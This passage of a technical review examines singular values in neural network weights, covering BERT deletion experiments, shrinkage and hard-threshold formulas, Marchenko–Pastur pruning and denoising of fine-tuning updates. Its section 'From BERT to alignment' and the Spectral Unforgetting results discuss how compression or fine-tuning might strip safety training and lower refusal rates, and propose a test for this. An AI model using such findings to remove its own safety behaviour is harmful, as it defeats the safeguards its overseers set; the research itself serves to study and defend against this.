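In all six types of matrix, deleting the largest tenth of the singular values hurt performance most. In the up-projection, deleting the smallest tenth also caused a large drop in performance, which is consistent with the non-random singular vectors and high overlaps at that end of the spectrum. Those vectors are therefore unlikely to all be unused directions.

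Some of the difference between the up-projection and the attention matrices could come from their shapes. In pure noise, the smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3% of the sum of squares in a 3072×768 matrix, but less than 0.1% in a square one. BERT's down-projection has the same proportions as its up-projection, so it is a fairer comparison than the attention matrices. But shape cannot explain why the smallest tenth should matter more than larger tenths of the same matrix.

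In the key matrices, singular vectors with small singular values also looked non-random, but deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values had no significant effect on BoolQ performance. It did affect performance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Staats and colleagues plausibly conclude that pretraining stored information in these components that the model does not need for BoolQ.

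BERT's key matrices are square, so these small values cannot be outliers below the bulk. The WiC result therefore supports the claim that values inside the bulk can matter. Staats and colleagues also found that removing larger portions of the random-looking spectrum significantly degraded BERT. They attribute this to later layers adapting to particular random values, as in their networks with frozen layers, but small learned components could also explain it.

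### When deleting small values helps

Earlier findings seemed to conflict on whether small singular values are useful. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (Hsu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) found that they were important to the performance of fine-tuned models. *The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that deleting them could improve a language model, sometimes substantially.

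Staats and colleagues propose that the order of operations explains the disagreement. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before removing singular values, whereas Sharma and colleagues tested theirs without further fine-tuning. To test this explanation, Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values from every BERT matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on BoolQ.

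Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning caused a significant drop in accuracy, but when the researchers deleted them before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five ordinary runs. Deleting the largest tenth was very damaging in either order. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects the smallest singular values and their vectors.

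The experiment clearly shows that the order of deletion and fine-tuning matters, but a simpler explanation is that only a model fine-tuned after the deletion can adapt to it. Engineers rely on this recovery when they compress networks. *Low-Rank Prehab* compares compression to surgery and the fine-tuning that follows to "rehab". The same difference between the two orders could therefore appear even if fine-tuning had changed all parts of the spectrum equally.

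The result is informative despite the recovery, because BoolQ has only about 9,400 training examples, too few to relearn much of what BERT acquired in pretraining. Either the smallest tenth of singular values held little that BERT needed for BoolQ before fine-tuning, or the rest of the network could easily compensate for their loss. In either case, we still don't know where the network stored what it learned in fine-tuning.

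A better test would undo the fine-tuning in one part of the spectrum and keep the pretrained weights there. Let ΔW be the fine-tuned matrix minus the pretrained one, and let P be the sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the smallest tenth of the pretrained matrix's singular values. Then

W_test = W_fine-tuned − ΔW·P

cancels only the changes to how the matrix treats those input directions. If accuracy falls further than it does for other tenths, those changes were especially important. A simple measurement could come first. If fine-tuning had no preference for any input direction, each tenth would contain about 10% of the squared norm of ΔW.

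The two earlier studies may not conflict much. Sharma and colleagues removed singular values from selected layers and matrices, whereas the order experiment removed them from nearly the whole network at once. Deleting noise from one well-chosen matrix can help even if deleting the smallest values everywhere does harm. In the linear example, both effects occur within a single matrix.

### From BERT to alignment

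Staats and colleagues extend their explanation to alignment, the training that makes a language model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They suggest that alignment may be stored in small singular values, so compressing an aligned model could remove its alignment. They also suggest that the improvements Sharma and colleagues saw may come from undoing alignment, since alignment can make a model worse at some tasks.

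The experiment gives this idea very little support. BERT has about 110 million parameters, does not generate text as a chatbot does, and was fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, not to behave safely. The fine-tuned model scored only about 12 points higher on BoolQ than the roughly 62% it would get by answering "yes" every time. Undoing alignment also cannot explain all of the improvements in the earlier study, because much of that study used GPT-J, a language model with no alignment training. Staats and colleagues describe the idea as speculation and leave it out of the abstract of their final version.

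*Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a later personal project, repeated the removal tests on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, using ordinary fine-tuning on several language tasks. The smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning but mattered less after longer training. If that holds more widely, the drop in the BoolQ experiment may depend on when the fine-tuning stopped.

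*Shortcuts in the Tail* studies the singular values of ΔW, the change in weights from fine-tuning, in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but misleads the model elsewhere. Keeping only the largest components of ΔW reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts on all four benchmarks, by up to a factor of five, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The small components in these models were therefore mostly unnecessary for the task and partly harmful.

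This does not contradict Staats and colleagues, because a small component of ΔW is different from a small component of W. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.3·uvᵀ, where u and v are the singular vectors of the smallest singular value of W. This change is the largest component of ΔW, even though it lies entirely along the weakest direction of W. Removing the smallest components of ΔW would keep the change. Removing those of W before fine-tuning would also leave it intact, since fine-tuning adds it afterwards.

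Some efficient fine-tuning methods also start from particular singular directions of the pretrained matrix. They build on LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to them. Good results from starting with small singular directions are poor evidence that those directions store important knowledge or have room for new knowledge. Zhang (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, attributes the advantage of starting from singular directions to larger weight updates. A method that used fixed orthogonal directions, scaled to match the size of the pretrained weights, did as well or better.

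The alignment hypothesis should be tested directly on a safety-trained model whose base version is also available. Researchers could use the same calculation with W_test to cancel the safety training's changes along the weakest input directions, then measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it performs in general. As a control, they could cancel changes of equal norm along other directions. If the hypothesis is right, refusals will fall much more in the first case than in the control, while general performance will stay about the same in both.

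## Estimating the learned part of a noisy matrix

The usual way to denoise a weight matrix is to set the singular values in the bulk to zero and leave the outliers as they are. Under the signal-plus-noise model, shrinking all the outliers or dropping the weakest ones gives a better estimate of W_signal, because noise inflates the outliers' singular values and tilts their singular vectors away from the true ones.

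### Why 2.5 becomes 2.0 or 1.5

Suppose a square matrix has an outlier at 2.5. If we only want to know how strong the learned component is, the answer is 2.0, because a spike of strength θ produces an outlier at θ + 1/θ.

To reconstruct the component θuvᵀ, we also need its singular vectors, and we have only the observed ones, û and v̂. The estimate is therefore t·ûv̂ᵀ for some value t. Its squared error, summed over all the entries and in units of σ²n, is

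θ² + t² − 2θt·(u·û)(v·v̂)

This is smallest when t equals θ times the product of the two overlaps. For θ = 2, both squared overlaps are 0.75, so the product of the overlaps is also 0.75 and the best t is 1.5.

The estimate is lower than the true strength because a quarter of each observed vector's squared length lies in the wrong directions, so anything we put along those vectors adds error as well as signal. The squared error is 2.75 if we keep the outlier at 2.5, 2 if we lower it to 2.0, 1.75 if we lower it to 1.5, and 4 if we drop it.

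The best value also depends on how we measure the error, as *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (Gavish and Donoho, 2014) shows. If we want to minimize the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any input, 2.0 is better than 1.5 because it gives a factor of 1 instead of 1.15. Gavish and Donoho recommended undoing the inflation under this measure for matrices of any shape, but Leeb (2020) found in *Optimal singular value shrinkage for operator norm loss* that doing so is optimal only for square matrices.

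### The formulas for any shape

For an observed singular value s above the edge at 1+√q, undoing the inflation gives

θ = (1/√2)·√{s² − q − 1 + √[(s² − q − 1)² − 4q]}

and optimal shrinkage, which minimizes the squared error, gives

t = √[(s² − q − 1)² − 4q] / s

Both methods set singular values below the edge to zero. For a square matrix with an observed singular value s above the edge, the formula for the true strength simplifies to [s + √(s²−4)]/2, and the formula for the best estimate simplifies to √(s²−4). In a 4096×1024 matrix, an outlier at 2.30 corresponds to a true strength of 2.0, and the best estimate is 1.71. This estimate is closer to the true strength than it would be in a square matrix because noise tilts the singular vectors less.

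The singular values of an actual weight matrix must be divided by σ√n before the formulas are applied, and the results multiplied by σ√n afterwards. For example, if σ√n is 1.28, an outlier at 3.2 in the weights' original units implies a strength of 2.56, and the best estimate is 1.92.

The first formula follows Nishikawa and colleagues. The 2022 preprint of Staats and colleagues appears to omit the factor 1/√2. Without it, the correction would inflate an outlier at 2.5 further, to 2.83. Their plot shows the values moving down, so the omission is probably a misprint rather than an error in their calculations.

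### Keeping or dropping an outlier

Hard thresholding is simpler than shrinkage because it either keeps a singular value unchanged or sets it to zero. Gavish and Donoho (2013) derived the optimal cutoff in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*. For a square matrix, keeping the outlier from a spike of strength θ gives a squared error of 2 + 3/θ², and dropping it gives θ². These errors are equal when θ² = 3, so the cutoff is the outlier's value at that strength, √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.309.

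| True strength θ | Outlier | Error if kept | Error if reset to θ | Error if shrunk | Error if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 4.08 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 1.73 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 2 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.89 | 9 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 2.12 | 2 | 1.96 | 25 |

Cutting at the edge works badly for weak spikes, because keeping an outlier just above the edge gives about five times the error of dropping it. An outlier at 2.2 in a large square matrix is almost certainly not noise, but its singular vectors are so far from the true ones that including it makes the estimate worse. The edge is therefore the right cutoff for deciding whether a matrix contains structure, but the higher threshold is better for reconstructing it.

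For other shapes, the optimal hard threshold is

√{2(q+1) + 8q / [q + 1 + √(q² + 14q + 1)]}

The cutoff is 1.758 for a 4096×1024 matrix, whose noise edge is at 1.5. If σ is unknown, it can be estimated from the median singular value. The cutoff is then 2.858 times the median for a square matrix and 1.837 times the median for a 4096×1024 matrix. Because the cutoff is above the edge, it also leaves room for error in σ, and the estimate for a square matrix can be 13% too low before the cutoff falls to the true edge and begins to admit noise.

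In Gavish and Donoho's comparison, the largest possible error per spike in a square matrix is 2 for optimal shrinkage, 3 for the optimal hard threshold and 5 for a cutoff just above the edge. Soft thresholding can reach 6 because it subtracts 2 from every outlier, even the very strong ones.

All these results assume white noise and a fixed number of spikes in a very large matrix. *ScreeNOT* (2020) extends the hard threshold to correlated noise. A single threshold is still best for all signals, but it depends on the distribution of the noise's singular values, so 4/√3 no longer applies.

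### Filtering networks trained on wrong labels

Staats and colleagues tested whether this kind of correction improves a trained network. They trained fully connected image classifiers on photographs with up to 80% of the labels shuffled, using ten random seeds, and then filtered the weights:

1. Fit the bulk, and lower every singular value beyond its edge by undoing the inflation.
2. Keep the original ranking, even if a lowered value now lies inside the bulk.
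3. Set singular values to zero in that order, starting with the lowest rank.
4. Choose how many to remove from each layer by accuracy on 2,000 validation images, working from the last hidden layer to the first.
5. Measure the final accuracy on 8,000 other images.

Filtering raised accuracy by up to 6%. With 20% of the labels shuffled, the average gain was about 1%, and it grew with more label noise. In the first two layers, lowering the outliers as well as removing small values generally worked better than removal alone. Before filtering, networks scored 57.0% when trained on correct labels and 40.6% when trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, so even a gain of six points would recover little more than a third of the loss.

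The method did not help in two other cases: networks trained for much longer than they needed to fit their training data, and a pretrained VGG19 that Staats and colleagues downloaded. Filtering the first two layers they treated in VGG19 raised validation accuracy by 0.3%, but the gain disappeared on the test images. Lowering outliers in its last layers could reduce accuracy.

This method relies only partly on random matrix theory. The fitted edge determines which outliers to lower, but the validation images determine how many values to remove. The experiment used the estimate that would turn 2.5 into 2.0 in a square matrix, so it doesn't show whether optimal shrinkage, which gives a lower value, would have worked better.

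### Scoring a threshold by estimated overlap

Nishikawa and colleagues use the same theory to score thresholds without test data. For each outlier, they undo the inflation and calculate how much its singular vector should overlap with the true one. The score is the average squared overlap, with each outlier weighted by its distance above the edge.

To check the score against accuracy, they took one layer from each of three small image networks and varied the number of singular values they kept, from one value to 20% of the total. Over ten runs, the average correlation between score and accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93, depending on the network and dataset.

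This is weaker support than it looks, because the score tends to favour lower thresholds. A lower estimate of σ makes every outlier look stronger relative to the noise, which raises its estimated overlap. For an outlier at 2.5 in a square matrix, underestimating σ by 10% raises the estimated squared overlap from 0.75 to 0.82. Nishikawa and colleagues' comparison of two fitting methods fits this pattern. In the 14 cases where the methods kept different numbers of singular values, the one that kept more always scored at least as high. Accuracy also tends to rise as a layer keeps more of its singular values, so the score and accuracy would correlate even if the score didn't indicate where the noise ends.

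Large differences in score can also correspond to small differences in accuracy. When Nishikawa and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 256, the score of one layer fell from 0.950 to 0.829, but the network's accuracy fell only from 98.43% to 98.24%. The score reasonably summarizes how reliable the outliers' vectors are if σ is right, but it can't be used to find σ.

### Marchenko–Pastur pruning

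Berlyand, Shmalo and their colleagues have made the most sustained attempt to turn the Marchenko–Pastur edge into a compression method. The latest version, in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026), relies less on both the edge and the assumption of randomness than their 2023 and 2025 work.

Its main guarantee concerns a removed part R of any kind. If x is the layer's input for a training image, removing R changes each of the network's final scores by at most

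L × (largest entry of Rx, ignoring signs)

where L limits how much the later layers can amplify a change. The network's prediction for an image stays the same if its highest score leads the second highest by more than twice this amount. The guarantee allows for later layers that have adapted to R, because their sensitivity is part of L.

The randomness of R matters only as a reason to expect Rx to have small entries. If R is a 4096×4096 matrix of Gaussian noise with σ√n = 1 and is independent of an input x of length 1, then with 99% probability no entry of Rx exceeds about 0.08. The bound on the final scores is also small only if L is not large, and the analysis assumes that L is independent of R. Berlyand and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of L for modern transformer layers, so the guarantee doesn't explain the accuracy of the transformers they pruned. It also covers only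 training images.

They also prove that the random part vanishes by the end of training under L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. The proof assumes that training converges and that removing the random part would barely affect the outputs. Yet in one matrix of a trained vision transformer, the fitted bulk still contained 99.73% of the singular values, so at least one assumption must fail there. Training may have stopped too early, batch noise may keep adding randomness to the weights, or the network may depend on what is in the bulk.

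The experiments compare several ways of setting individual weights to zero in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 85.11% accuracy. The first method removes the smallest weights. The second prunes the part of each matrix below the fitted edge. The third, SER (sparsify–estimate–restore), removes too many weights and then restores the most useful ones. It uses the Marchenko–Pastur fit only to help decide how much to prune each layer. All the methods include brief retraining.

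| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Below the edge | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.87% | 84.97% | 84.76% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.27% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 77.94% |

Using the edge helps, but SER does much better than the edge alone at high sparsity. Berlyand and colleagues call a direct cut at the edge too coarse for modern vision transformers, and they don't claim that every direction below it is noise. This position is considerably weaker than the earlier assumption that the random part adds nothing to accuracy.

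A hybrid of SER and removing the smallest weights also worked on other image classifiers. With half the weights removed, 15 models lost between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, with the largest loss in the small transformer DeiT-Tiny. A separate version keeps two of every four weights, a pattern that some graphics processors can run faster. This version, combined with merging similar image patches, cut ViT-B/16's arithmetic by about 60% and its accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing the smallest weights in the same pattern lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The paper tests no language models.

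### Denoising fine-tuning updates

Language models provide a more favourable case, in which the matrix to denoise is the change fine-tuning makes to the weights. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks each, which often damaged unrelated abilities. For example, after training on medical questions, Qwen's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

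The repair method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and applies the optimal hard threshold to each difference, using the median to estimate σ. It then adds the surviving components back to the original weights. The method requires no training or test data.

Across nine benchmarks, fine-tuning had lowered 30 scores by at least three points and raised 55 by at least as much. The repair recovered an average of 81% of the losses and kept 73% of the gains, as well as 97% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. The closest competitor, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, recovered 76% of the losses and kept 56% of the gains. The repair's main advantage over averaging is therefore that it keeps more of the gains. The repair was better overall for Qwen, while averaging was better on four of Llama's seven tasks and tied on two.

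The repair also restored some safety behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, lowered its rate of refusing harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%. Training Qwen on medical questions, however, raised its refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%, below its rate before the training.

These results suggest that much of the bulk of a fine-tuning update isn't needed, but they don't show that it is random. None of the competing methods in the main comparison works on singular values, so a different cutoff might work equally well. Removing part of an update is safer than removing part of a whole weight matrix, because it moves the weights back toward a network that already worked. Abro and Tahir note that the method would fail if the useful part of the update were spread over many small components.

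Gradients in private training fit the theory even better, because differentially private training adds Gaussian noise of known strength to each gradient to limit what the model can reveal about any one training example. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, applied optimal shrinkage to these noisy gradients while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Their method needed 16% to 75% fewer steps to match the standard method's accuracy at step 200. To match its accuracy at step 400, their method needed 16% to 48% fewer steps in seven of eight comparisons and no fewer in the eighth.

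They made two changes to the textbook method. They denoise a gradient only if its largest singular value is at least 2% beyond the edge, and they rescale the denoised gradient to its original length. The rescaling undoes the overall shrinkage, so only the relative sizes of the components matter.

### Error in the weights and loss in the network

The main objection to all of these estimates is that a small squared error in the weights doesn't guarantee a small loss in the network, partly because real inputs are much stronger along some directions than others.

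This can change the best estimate considerably. Take the outlier at 2.5 again, and suppose the mean squared input is c along the true direction v and 1 along every other direction. If we minimize the error in the layer's output instead of the error in its weights, the best value for the outlier becomes

1.5c / (0.25 + 0.75c)

This equals 1.5 when c is 1, as before, but it rises to 1.94 when c is 10 and falls to 0.46 when c is 0.1. When the inputs are strong along v, the wrong directions in v̂ add little error, so less shrinkage is needed.

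The standard reply is to weight the error by the layer's activations. We can do this by whitening the inputs, as in *SVD-LLM*, and denoising WS instead of W. The noise in WS isn't white, so we would have to replace 4/√3 with a threshold for correlated noise, such as *ScreeNOT*'s, and estimate the distribution of that noise's singular values. Berlyand and colleagues use activations more directly, by multiplying the removed part by the layer's inputs.

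Even with weighting by activations, W_signal may be the wrong target. Later layers may have adapted to the noise in W, so even a perfect estimate of W_signal could break the network. Denoising should help most when the noise is harmful or the network has had little chance to adapt to it. That would explain why denoising worked with shuffled labels, fine-tuning updates and private gradients, but not with VGG19.

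*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) avoids choosing a target matrix by estimating the loss itself. It approximates the change in loss with a quadratic function of the changes in the singular values. After it removes some singular values, it adjusts the others by

H_kk⁻¹ · H_kr · s_r

Here s_r contains the removed singular values, H_kk is the curvature of the loss with respect to the kept values, and H_kr measures how the kept and removed values interact. For example, suppose one singular value of 1 is removed and one other is kept. If H_kk is 2 and H_kr is 1, the kept value should rise by 0.5. Optimal shrinkage would never raise the kept value, because it corrects for noise and not for the removal of other components.

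The two methods could be compared on the same outliers. If the values that minimize the loss were close to √(s²−4) in square matrices, the noise model would describe something that affects the network's performance. If they stayed near the observed values, the network would have adapted to its noise, and shrinking the outliers would increase the loss.
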